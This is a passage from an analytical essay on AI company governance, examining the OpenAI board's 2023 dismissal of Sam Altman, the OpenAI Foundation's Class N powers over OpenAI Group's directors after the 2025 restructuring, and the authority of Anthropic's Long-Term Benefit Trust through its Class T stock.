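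McCauley divided the board's concerns into three groups: Altman's resistance to oversight, his lies, and the complaints of senior managers. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. She thought the nonprofit structure could work only if the company's leaders kept the board informed, and that the board was losing that information as the risks of AI were about to grow.

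Murati's recorded testimony supports part of this account. She said Altman told one person one thing and another person the opposite, and was at times deceptive with her, as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported. Toner said that Murati and Sutskever had supplied the documents behind the board's decision. Toner and McCauley had their own decision to defend, so it matters that two executives who later helped Altman return, or at least asked for his return, described his conduct in similar terms.

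McCauley's testimony, which linked the dismissal to the growing stakes of AI, is compatible with WilmerHale's finding that safety had not motivated it, because a board of part-time directors learns about safety mostly from the chief executive. If it cannot believe him, it cannot supervise safety, even if it has no complaint about any particular product. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, made a related point as an expert witness for Musk. Musk's lawyers claimed that Altman had released a model without a safety review and had wrongly told others that it did not need one. Schizer testified that, if this was true, a nonprofit's board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's side paid him $1,500 an hour, and he had to assume the facts on which he based his opinion.

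The evidence also suggests that the board prepared very unevenly. One director had considered his concerns about Altman for about a year and put them in a long memo. Yet the board had apparently given little thought to what the employees, Microsoft and its own interim chief executive would do on the first weekend.

### Formal and real authority

The board had formal authority but lacked real authority, as the economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) defines those terms. Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over decisions. One of the paper's examples is a board and its managers.

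In their model, a principal (here the board) and an agent (the chief executive) must choose one of several projects. The principal learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and the agent with probability e. An informed principal picks the project she prefers. If only the agent is informed, the principal accepts his proposal, because choosing blindly could be worse. The agent therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E) × e, even though the principal could overrule him at any time. Suppose a board understands 20% of the company's major decisions well enough to judge them and the chief executive understands 90%. The chief executive's choice then prevails in 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of cases. The board's choice prevails in 20%, and in the other 8% neither knows enough to act.

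This describes OpenAI before the dismissal quite well. The board learned about ChatGPT from Twitter, so its E for product decisions was very low, whatever powers the bylaws gave it. The same idea may also explain why the directors took candour so seriously, since an agent who gives false information lowers E further.

The basic model does not explain the days after the dismissal. In it, a principal with formal authority can always reverse a subordinate's decision, and the reversal holds. OpenAI's directors overruled their chief executive, but their decision lasted four days. Aghion and Tirole mention a variant that fits better, in which subordinates can quit if a decision would harm them too much. They also quote an older definition by the economist Herbert Simon, in which a boss has authority only as far as the worker accepts it. OpenAI's employees did not accept the dismissal, and Microsoft's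 offer meant they could quit without losing much.

The board therefore lacked a workforce that would stay, as well as money and computing power. OpenAI wrote in *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* that it had estimated needing about $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence, far more than it could get in donations. So the nonprofit had turned to investors, and Microsoft supplied most of what the company needed. On 20 November, Confino (2023) wrote in Fortune that OpenAI's board structure still prevented Microsoft's chief executive from telling the company what to do. The columnist Matt Levine argued the same day that Microsoft's $13 billion essentially gave it implicit control (Fortune, 2023). Confino was right about formal authority, but Levine's view better matched what happened the next day.

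The board also had no successor who would stand by its decision. Murati knew much of the case against Altman but still worked for his return, and Shear had no time to win the staff over. The directors could not count on the company's lawyers either. Toner later said that one of them had tried to pressure her with an "intimidation" tactic, according to Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*. The board did have outside advisers, whom WilmerHale interviewed, but managers who wanted Altman back still supervised the employees and ran the company's daily operations.

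*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI's founders guarded against profit-seeking stockholders but overlooked "superstakeholders", its term for employees and suppliers with a large share in the company's future profits. These groups had no vote on the board, but the board could not run the company without them. Even Sutskever, the director with the deciding vote, may have had money at stake. In its announcement, OpenAI said only that the independent directors held no equity, and Sutskever told the court in 2026 that he had a stake worth about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

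### Was the power unusable, or did the board use it badly?

Some observers concluded that the board's power had never been real. "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad," the philosopher Toby Ord told Guest and Meaker. The behaviour of Murati and Sutskever is the clearest support for this view. Many employees may have signed the letter because they did not know the board's reasons, but these two had supplied much of the evidence. Sutskever had written the long memo that made the strongest case against Altman and had thought dismissal appropriate, but he reversed his position within a week of the firing, once the company seemed likely to fall apart. A better public statement might therefore not have persuaded the other employees either. The first resignations also came within hours, before Microsoft had offered anyone a job.

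Other evidence suggests that the directors could have used their power effectively but handled the dismissal badly. WilmerHale found that they had acted hastily, without a full inquiry, and had not foreseen the instability. Later in November 2023, WABE's *How OpenAI's origins explain the Sam Altman drama* noted that the board had given only a vague reason, although it had "complete, unchecked power" to remove the chief executive. Employees heard from Altman's side that the dismissal was an evil coup, while the 52-page memo stayed private. The directors could have agreed terms with a successor first, prepared two or three examples of the conduct they objected to and called Microsoft before the news broke. They seem to have done none of this well, so nobody can know how the staff would have reacted to a better-run dismissal.

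The board may have had good reasons for its secrecy. Altman, who could rally nearly all of the staff in three days, might have stopped the vote if he had received 48 hours' notice, since he only needed to win back one director. Publishing examples could also have exposed the managers who had supplied them and still worked at OpenAI. But these reasons apply mostly to the time before the vote and do not explain why the board had so little to tell its employees afterwards.

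*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the precise dynamics of the dismissal as still contested three years later. On the evidence so far, the board clearly had the power to dismiss Altman and used it. The directors could not keep him out because they depended on people they had neither consulted nor prepared. Better preparation would have improved their chances, but it would not have given them another source of computing power or removed the employees' interest in their shares.

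More careful drafting would not have made the dismissal last either. The clauses for Larkfield AI would bar reappointing a dismissed chief executive for two years without the nonprofit's consent, but at OpenAI the nonprofit's board gave that consent. According to Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, investors balked at the nonprofit's control after the dismissal. The company's plans to remove that control led to the restructuring of October 2025.

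## The OpenAI Foundation's power over directors since 2025

OpenAI's first restructuring plan, from December 2024, would have left the nonprofit with no more say over the business than any other minority stockholder. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, resisted the plan. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control of a new public benefit corporation. The extent of the nonprofit's power over directors remained undecided until late October 2025, when a memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) and a statement of no objection from Delaware settled the terms. Under these terms, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and removes the directors of the new company, OpenAI Group.

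### How the Foundation fills and empties a seat

The Foundation exercises its power over directors through Class N stock, a class of OpenAI Group's common stock that only the Foundation holds. This stock is separate from the Foundation's ordinary financial stake. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, when the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of the company's equity, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held 47%.

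To fill a seat on OpenAI Group's board, the Foundation's board first chooses a candidate by a vote under the Foundation's own rules. The Foundation then uses its Class N stock to elect that person. The other stockholders have no vote on the appointment. Delaware stockholders can normally act by signing a written consent, so the Foundation probably does not need to call a stockholder meeting.

Removal follows the same steps. The Foundation's board votes to remove a director of OpenAI Group, and the Foundation uses its Class N stock to do so. It can then appoint a successor. The California agreement lists no grounds for removal and requires no special majority for the vote, and OpenAI describes the Foundation as able to "replace directors at any time". The stock gives the Foundation this power only over directors, not over the chief executive.

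### "Sole" applies only to appointments

The California agreement gives the Foundation's board "the sole power and authority" to appoint OpenAI Group's directors, but omits "sole" when it gives the board "the power and authority" to remove them. The drafters stated the two powers separately, though "sole power to appoint and remove" would have been shorter.

The wording consistently applies "sole" to the Foundation's power to appoint directors, but not to its power to remove them. A later paragraph of the agreement protects the Foundation's "sole right" to appoint directors and does not mention removal. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) likewise describes the Foundation as having the "sole power and authority to appoint" directors, "as well as the power to remove" them.

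Some summaries omit this distinction. One that Mondaq published describes an "exclusive authority to appoint and remove" directors, which goes further than either state's wording. OpenAI's own description is accurate, but it says the Foundation can appoint and replace directors through special rights that only the Foundation holds, so a reader could wrongly conclude that nobody else can remove a director.

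### Other stockholders can remove directors too

Delaware approved OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation on 28 October 2025, according to Donovan's *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) cites a provision in Article V that also lets stockholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote. Stockholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Not For Private Gain is a campaign by lawyers and a former OpenAI employee who opposed the restructuring, but here it is describing a public filing.

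Under Delaware's default rule in section 141(k), only the Foundation's Class N stock could vote on removing directors without cause, which would have been better for the Foundation. OpenAI Group's certificate also gives the other stockholders a role. If they removed a director without cause, the director might argue that the statute reserves that decision to the Foundation, and it is hard to predict how a court would rule.

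The two-thirds requirement makes it difficult to remove a director against the Foundation's wishes. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, the other stockholders would need about nine-tenths of their combined 74% to reach two-thirds. They would also need Microsoft's support, because the remaining investors and employees hold only 47%. But the Foundation cannot block a removal alone, since that would take more than a third of the votes.

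New investment has probably weakened the Foundation's position since then. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. Not For Private Gain (2026) calculated that if all of that money bought new shares, the Foundation's stake fell to about 22.3%. The other stockholders would then need the votes of about 86% of their shares to remove a director if the Foundation opposed it.

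The limit of one-third a year matters more than the size of the vote. OpenAI Group had nine directors in September 2026, so the other stockholders could remove three of them in twelve months, two short of a majority. The Foundation fills each empty seat, and the California agreement does not bar it from choosing someone with the same views or reappointing the person who was removed. The other stockholders could therefore disrupt the board for years without electing a director.

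Still, the provision could influence directors without anyone using it. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that investors could target directors they consider too focused on the mission. Directors who want to keep their seats have a reason to avoid angering large investors as well as the Foundation. But the Foundation can act much more quickly, because it needs only a vote of its own board, while its opponents would have to organise a vote of stockholders with different interests.

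### How long the powers last

The Foundation keeps its powers "so long as" it holds Class N stock, so it could sell all of its ordinary shares and still appoint the entire board. But it would then lose the votes it can use to resist other stockholders' attempts to remove directors.

The Foundation's board alone decides whether to give up the Class N stock. The agreement does not require it to do so by a certain date or when the company reaches a certain size. If the board did give up the stock, the other stockholders would presumably elect OpenAI Group's directors in the usual way, unless the certificate provides otherwise.

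While the Foundation holds Class N stock, several of its approval rights let it block changes that would weaken that stock. OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to issue more Class N stock, which could give someone else a share of the power to appoint directors. With one exception, it also needs approval to create or issue any other stock that can vote in director elections. Changes to its certificate or bylaws require approval if they would "disproportionately and adversely" affect the Foundation's rights as the holder of Class N stock.

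The exception concerns Class B common stock, which OpenAI Group can authorise freely and issue to pay for acquisitions. The agreement does not explain the exception, which would be unnecessary if Class B stock never carried a vote on directors. Since the Foundation has the sole power to appoint directors, the Class B vote may concern removals, or it may begin only if the Foundation gives up its Class N stock.

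The phrase "disproportionately and adversely" could also cause disputes. Suppose OpenAI Group wanted to let stockholders remove a director with one-half of the vote instead of two-thirds. The Foundation could argue that the change would harm it more than anyone else, because it appoints all the directors. The company might reply that the Foundation's own power to appoint and remove directors would stay the same. The Foundation probably has the better argument, but a clause that explicitly covered changes to the removal vote would have avoided the question.

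The Foundation must also give California's attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to certain changes, including a change of control of OpenAI Group and any amendment that would end the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors or materially reduce the rights of Class N stock. Giving up the stock is not on the list. It would probably count as a change of control, but the agreement does not define that term. The attorney general can use the notice period to examine a proposal, with experts the Foundation pays for if necessary, but has no express right to veto it.

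All of these approval rights end if the Foundation gives up its Class N stock. It would then lose both its power over directors and its protection against changes to that power, so it matters who sits on the Foundation's board.

### The same people on two boards

When the restructuring took effect, the Foundation had eight directors, seven of whom also sat on OpenAI Group's board. The seven were the chair, Bret Taylor; Sam Altman; Adam D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023; Sue Desmond-Hellmann; Paul Nakasone; Adebayo Ogunlesi; and Nicole Seligman. The eighth was Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. The California agreement bars the committee's chair from OpenAI Group's board. He may attend all of that board's meetings as a non-voting observer and receives the information that its directors regularly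 get.

In July 2026, David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the American bank BNY, also joined both boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). In September, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to its own board only.

| Date | Directors of the Foundation | Also directors of OpenAI Group | Foundation only |
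|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 8 | 7 | Kolter |
| July 2026 | 10 | 9 | Kolter |
| September 2026 | 11 | 9 | Kolter and Christiano |

All seven original members of OpenAI Group's board were still serving in early September 2026, so it seems that neither the Foundation nor the other stockholders had removed any director in the company's first ten months.

Christiano's appointment came seven weeks before a deadline in the restructuring agreements, which gave the Foundation until 28 October 2026, a year after the restructuring, to have a second director who did not sit on OpenAI Group's board. The appointment meets the terms that the Delaware Department of Justice announced, which require at least two such directors, including the committee's chair.

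California's wording is slightly different. It requires that "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director", in addition to the committee's chair, serve only on the nonprofit's board. In an agreement from October 2025, "current" could well mean someone who was already a director then, and Christiano was not. OpenAI seems to have understood it that way, since it wrote that a second Foundation director would "transition" to the Foundation's board alone. But the word could also mean anyone who is a director when the year ends.

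The Foundation met the requirement by adding a new person, so no one had to give up a seat on OpenAI Group's board. If one of the ten existing directors had left that board instead, eight people would have remained on both boards. California's attorney general may not mind, because the agreement's apparent purpose was to have at least two directors without a vote at the company. The campaigners at Not For Private Gain had themselves asked for a new director with relevant expertise.

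Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later advised the US government on AI (Raj, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*). He seems willing to criticise the company. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. But he has only one of eleven votes at the Foundation and, like Kolter, no vote at OpenAI Group.

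### Can these directors oversee themselves?

If Kolter and Christiano concluded that OpenAI Group's board had neglected the mission and that some of its members should be removed, they would need four more votes, assuming all eleven Foundation directors vote and a simple majority decides. Those votes would have to come from the other nine Foundation directors, all of whom sit on the Group board. The California agreement does not require directors to abstain from votes on their own removal, although OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies might.

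In Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*, Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise Not For Private Gain, argued that the near-complete overlap between the boards of the Foundation and OpenAI Group significantly undermines the nonprofit's power to appoint and remove directors. His concern applies even if everyone acts in good faith. People tend to think their own decisions were reasonable, and directors who have just approved a plan at OpenAI Group are unlikely to conclude soon afterwards, as directors of the Foundation, that they should be removed for it.

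Directors who sit on both boards have different duties on each. Foundation directors must serve the mission and the public. On questions of safety and security, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission, so the two duties largely coincide. On other questions, they must balance the mission against the interests of stockholders and others. Not For Private Gain gives lobbying as an example. OpenAI Group's directors might lawfully support a campaign against a new regulation because blocking the regulation would save investors a great deal of money. As Foundation directors, they would have to ask whether the campaign harmed the public and whether those who approved it should keep their seats.

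The campaigners wrote that even the most conscientious directors would find it hard to keep the two roles apart consistently. If the people on both boards put the company first, they wrote, the Foundation's power over directors would be "effectively meaningless" as a protection for the mission. It would then mainly strengthen those directors against large stockholders such as Microsoft. They pointed to a *Financial Times* report from February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defence against a takeover by Elon Musk. A defence against takeovers can also protect the mission, since a hostile buyer might care about it even less.

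OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance" and to let the mission and commercial success advance together. This argument has some merit, because the nonprofit's old board lacked information about the company, and a separate Foundation board might again know only what managers chose to tell it. People who attend OpenAI Group's board meetings hear about its plans earlier and in more detail. Two boards with different members could also spend months in conflict, with nobody sure who was in charge.

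But observers can provide much of the same information. As an observer, Kolter receives the papers sent to OpenAI Group's directors and can attend their meetings, but he has no votes of his own to judge afterwards. The Foundation could have given several more of its directors this role. The need for information is therefore a good reason to connect the boards closely, but a weaker reason for nine people to vote on both.

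The restructuring agreements deal with the problem partly through rules on independence. A majority of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent, meaning that they are not employees or managers and have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgement. OpenAI Group's board decides whether any of its own members has such a relationship or interest.

Altman is the only employee on the board, so eight of its nine directors could count as independent. Not For Private Gain lists commercial ties to OpenAI or its market for six of the nine:

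- Altman has invested in partners and suppliers of OpenAI.
- Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models.
- D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer.
- Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres.
- Vélez and Vince each run a bank that is an OpenAI customer.

If all of these ties disqualified directors, only three of the nine would be independent and OpenAI Group would fail the test. That standard is probably too strict, at least for the two banks. As customers, they want good service at a low price and do not necessarily gain when OpenAI earns more. Taylor and D'Angelo have closer ties, because their companies build products on OpenAI's models and could suffer if they fell out with its management.

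The independence rule concerns a director's ties to the company's management and business, so it would not solve the problem of overlap between the two boards even if every director passed. A retired general with no investments in AI can satisfy the rule and still have to judge, at the Foundation, what he did at OpenAI Group.

The California agreement addresses the overlap more directly by requiring people on both boards to attend annual training on their duties to each. OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training, so a company employee helps teach the Foundation's directors how to oversee the company. The training can help directors notice when their duties conflict, but it cannot give them a reason to vote against themselves.

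The public knows little about how the directors manage these conflicts. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose cases in which the two duties had conflicted, and to say whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers. Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave some indication of his view at the *Musk v. Altman* trial. A lawyer asked him whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research. He replied that OpenAI Group "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The question was only about research, but "grantmaking organization" is still a strange description of a body whose most important power is to choose the company's directors.

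### What a stock market listing could change

On the day the restructuring closed, Altman called a stock market listing "the most likely path" for OpenAI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The company has since made some preparations, including appointing Vince to chair the board's audit committee, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO*. In August 2026, OpenAI's finance chief told employees that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner, according to a CNBC report cited by Not For Private Gain.

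A stock market listing would not by itself end the Foundation's power over directors. The California agreement ties that power to the Class N stock and makes no exception for a public company. The Foundation would still choose every director, and the new public stockholders would have no vote on who joins the board.

However, companies usually rewrite their certificate of incorporation before they list, which would be an obvious time to change the Class N stock. Banks or large investors might argue that the shares would sell for more if ordinary stockholders could elect some of the directors. OpenAI Group would need the Foundation's approval for the change, and the Foundation would have to notify California's attorney general first. But most of the people deciding on the Foundation's behalf would also be directors of OpenAI Group, which would want to sell the shares. Not For Private Gain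 found no amendments to the certificate between the restructuring and September 2026. It asked OpenAI to use its first annual report on the mission to confirm that the Foundation's powers would survive a listing.

A listing could also change how likely other stockholders are to remove a director, even if the certificate stayed the same. If the Foundation held 22.3% before the listing and OpenAI Group sold new shares equal to a tenth of the enlarged company, the Foundation's stake would fall further, to about 20%. The other stockholders would then need roughly 83% of their own shares to remove a director against its wishes, compared with about 90% in October 2025. A vote of that size would be hard to organise among thousands of public investors, many of whom never vote. But anyone with enough money could buy shares and campaign for a director's removal, which is much harder at a private company.

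OpenAI Group would at least have to make its bylaws public and explain to buyers who controls the board, how stockholders can remove a director, and what would happen if the Foundation gave up its Class N stock.

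## The Anthropic trust's power over directors

No member of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust sits on the company's board, so the trustees never have to judge decisions they made as directors. Most members of the OpenAI Foundation's board do, because they also sit on the board of OpenAI Group. But the Trust fills only four of Anthropic's seven board seats, while the Foundation fills every seat at OpenAI Group. The Trust's appointees lose their majority when one of the four leaves, which happened within two months of their gaining it.

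### A trust that serves a purpose

In an ordinary trust, the trustees hold property for named people, who can go to court if the trustees neglect their interests. Delaware also allows purpose trusts, whose trustees hold property to achieve an aim rather than to benefit particular people. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, and its most important property is its stock in Anthropic.

The Trust has the same purpose as the company. According to Morley and colleagues, the trustees must use their powers so that Anthropic combines pursuing profit with its mission and a commitment to the people its conduct affects. The trustees therefore have to consider investors' returns as well as the mission, unlike the OpenAI Foundation's directors. A trustee who elected directors with no interest in profit, or with no interest in safety, would arguably be neglecting the Trust's purpose.

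The Trust's power over the board comes from Class T stock, which Anthropic created in 2023 when it closed its Series C funding round. At first there were a few Class T shares with a very small financial claim. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, only one remained by October 2026, and under the terms of the stock market listing it has no economic rights and generally no vote on other stockholder matters. Anthropic can sell any number of ordinary shares without weakening the Trust's separate vote on directors.

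The Trust is designed to have five voting trustees. A Delaware trust company also serves as an administrative trustee, with narrow powers meant to keep the Trust under Delaware's law and courts.

### How people join and leave the Trust

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023, after a year-long search. They were Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who became chair; Jason Matheny of the research organisation RAND; Kanika Bahl of the development charity Evidence Action; Zach Robinson of the charity Effective Ventures US; and Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026.

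Since then, the sitting trustees have elected new ones. Before electing anyone, they must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views, but according to Morley and colleagues, the company has no veto. The company still strongly influenced the Trust's character, because it selected the first trustees, who then began choosing their own successors.

Trustees serve one year at a time. Morley and colleagues present the short term as a form of accountability, since each trustee's colleagues regularly reassess him or her. It also leaves dissenters somewhat exposed, because a majority can get rid of a difficult colleague without proving misconduct by waiting for the term to end. This conflicts with Yoshino and Lemos's advice on protecting overseers. If the duty to consult the company also covers reappointments, Anthropic's chief executive can comment every year on the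 people who choose most of his board.

New trustees must have no financial stake in Anthropic, but this rule does not exclude friends of the founders or people who share their view of how AI should develop. The consultation process may favour candidates who are both.

Matheny and Christiano were the first trustees to leave, and Christiano went to work on AI safety for the US government in 2024. The terms of Bahl and Robinson ended around January 2026, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust*. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined in July. Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust* reported that Cuéllar was still a trustee then, but he had left by late October.

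On 21 October 2026 Anthropic announced that Christopher Stubbs, a physicist and former dean of science at Harvard, had joined the Trust, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. He filled one of two vacancies. The other three trustees were Shah, Bernanke and Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*). Shah is the only one of the first five trustees still serving.

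### From one seat to a majority

Anthropic's investment documents from its first large funding round, in 2021, provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee", which was not due to elect a director until 2023. The company used the time to improve the legal structure and replaced the committee with the Trust.

Under the 2023 design, the Trust could at first elect one of Anthropic's five directors. This number would rise to two and then three, either after a set time or once the company had raised set amounts of money, so that the Trust would elect a majority within four years at the latest. Anthropic said it delayed the Trust's full power because it wanted to be able to correct an experimental structure and because it thought young companies often work best with fewer people involved in their governance. It also created a seat for a director elected by its Series C and later investors.

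When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Anthropic's Trust was still in its first phase. Investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. He told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*.

The Trust then took about two years to build its majority.

| Date | Change on Anthropic's board | Directors elected by the Trust | Other directors |
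|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Jay Kreps joins and Luke Muehlhauser leaves | 1 | 3 |
| May 2025 | Reed Hastings joins | 2 | 3 |
| By April 2026 | Chris Liddell joins | 3 | 3 |
| April 2026 | Vas Narasimhan joins | 4 | 3 |
| May 2026 | Kreps leaves | 3 | 3 |

Kreps runs the data-software company Confluent, and Hastings co-founded Netflix. Liddell is a former official in Donald Trump's White House, and Narasimhan is the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Throughout this period, the other three directors were Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, its president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors elected.

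By mid-2025 the two founders, the investors' director and the Trust's two directors filled all five seats. Giving the Trust three of the five, as planned in 2023, would have required a founder or the investors' director to leave. Anthropic instead enlarged the board to seven, which let all three stay. The Trust ended up with four of the seven seats, or 57%, compared with 60% on a five-seat board.

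When Narasimhan joined in April 2026, Anthropic wrote that "Trust-appointed directors now make up a majority of the Board", but did not say which directors it was counting. The figures in the table follow *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post based on the certificate of incorporation in force that October. The post treats Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan as the Trust's directors and the fourth Trust seat as vacant.

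Kreps's departure did more than remove one of the board's seven votes. According to loops, the chief executive breaks ties on the board, so Dario Amodei would have decided any vote that split three to three. The seat was still vacant on 7 October, more than four months later. During that time, the Trust's three remaining directors could not outvote the two founders and the investors' director. They may not have wanted to, since nothing suggests that the board divided along these lines.

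Earlier versions of the certificate also limited what a Trust majority could do. For certain matters listed in a private agreement, the company needed the approval of either the investors' director or 61% of all directors. A Trust-elected majority of three directors out of five (60%) or four out of seven (57%) would therefore have needed at least one more vote. The certificate in force in October 2026 no longer contained this rule, though loops thinks that a private agreement with investors probably still gives their director some powers.

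### The terms of the stock market listing

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which contains the prospectus for investors, on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. The prospectus, as revised in November, keeps the single Class T share and provides for five independent trustees, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, although only four were serving when Stubbs joined.

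The Trust's Class T share lets it elect and remove the "Class T directors", whose seats make up a majority of the board's authorised seats. All other voting stockholders together elect the remaining three directors, as Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains in its account of the final prospectus. The founders' Class F share carries 50.1% of that vote, so the founders can choose all three if they agree. Authorised seats include vacant ones, so the Class T directors can be a minority, or exactly half, of the sitting directors even though the Trust has a majority of the seats.

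The Trust appoints and removes the directors in its seats in the same two steps as the OpenAI Foundation. The trustees vote first, and then the Trust votes the share. The Trust cannot use the share to dismiss the chief executive directly, and it does not run the company or set its strategy.

The Class T share cannot cast a divided vote, so the trustees must settle any disagreement among themselves. The trust agreement governs how they vote, and it was still private in early October 2026. The number of trustees who must agree could matter a lot because the Trust has often had vacancies. The table below compares three voting rules that a five-member body might plausibly use.

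| Possible rule | Votes needed with three trustees serving | With four | With five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of the trustees in office | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Majority of all five places | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Two-thirds of all five places | Cannot be reached | 4 | 4 |

Just before Stubbs joined, three trustees were in office. Two of them could have removed a director under the first rule, but under the third, even all three together could not have removed anyone or filled the vacant seat. With four trustees, the first two rules both require three votes, so a two-two split leaves the board unchanged.

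The Trust's power to remove directors could also weaken later. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic's board will divide into three groups of similar size, whose members serve three-year terms, once most of the co-founders have left and their Class F share has gone. Delaware's default rule for such boards allows early removal only for cause. Unless Anthropic's certificate provides otherwise, the Trust might have to wait up to three years to replace a director who had done nothing wrong but whom the trustees no longer trusted to put safety first.

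The Trust was designed to make the board more independent. KSL reports that its power over the board also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, and controlled companies do not need an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, a senior executive, on its nominating and governance committee, which normally recommends new directors. The Trust can disregard the committee's advice about its own four seats, unless the company's documents give the committee a formal role in filling them.

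### The fourth seat

The Trust may have less power over one of the four Class T seats than over the others. thezvi, a newsletter that published a close reading of the prospectus, describes the Class T directors as a majority of the board, "except one of those seats is trickier". A condition on a single seat could determine who controls the board, especially if it gives the founders or a committee they control a say in who fills it.

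Suppose the founders elect the three ordinary directors and the Trust freely elects three others. Whoever chooses the seventh director then has a majority. If a committee of founders can only recommend someone for that seat, the trustees can elect another person and keep the Trust's majority.

The Trust's position is weaker if the committee must approve its candidate. The trustees and the founders could each reject the other's candidates, and the seat would stay empty until one side gave way. If the chief executive could still break ties on a board of six, the founders might be content to wait, so the trustees would be under more pressure to compromise.

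If the committee could name the director and the Trust had to vote for that person, the founders would in effect choose four of the seven directors. Someone summarizing the structure could still truthfully write that the Class T share elects a majority of the board.

The same condition would affect removal. Even if the trustees could dismiss the seventh director on their own, they would need the committee's cooperation to appoint a replacement. They could remove a director they thought was too close to the founders, but might not be able to replace them with someone more independent.

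### Slow appointments

Critics began to question the Trust's pace when it made its first appointment. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* welcomed the election of Kreps but questioned whether it had happened on schedule. The doubt has some basis, since the 2021 plan put the first election in 2023 and Kreps joined in 2024. By then Anthropic had raised $7 billion in a year, according to TIME, so it may already have passed some of the fundraising milestones that were supposed to give the Trust more seats.

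However, the milestones fixed when the Trust could elect a director and set no deadline for doing so. Anthropic had promised the Trust a majority within four years, and the April 2026 announcement came about a year before that limit. On the published terms, the Trust was therefore within its deadline for a majority, even if it was slow to use its earlier rights.

A shortage of trustees probably contributed to the delay. After Matheny and Christiano left, the three remaining trustees were each running another organisation. Recruiting a director for a company like Anthropic also takes time, since the candidate must be independent, willing to serve and acceptable to the trustees. The founders and the investors' director kept their seats throughout the delays, so only the Trust had less influence than the documents allowed while any of its seats stayed empty.

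The vacancy after Kreps's departure is harder to excuse than the early delays. By then the Trust had recruited four directors and already had a selection process, and Anthropic was preparing one of the largest stock market listings in history. The trustees could have restored their majority much sooner if they had kept a list of two or three candidates who had already agreed in principle to serve.

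### Business leaders or AI safety experts?

The second complaint is about the people the Trust has chosen. thezvi writes that the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The appointments fit that description. The Trust has put a software executive, the co-founder of a streaming service, a former White House official and the head of a drug company on the board. Muehlhauser, who left the board when Kreps joined, worked at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research. The current trustees come from global health, national security, economics and physics. Christiano was the only founding trustee whose career was in AI safety research, and no current trustee has a similar background.

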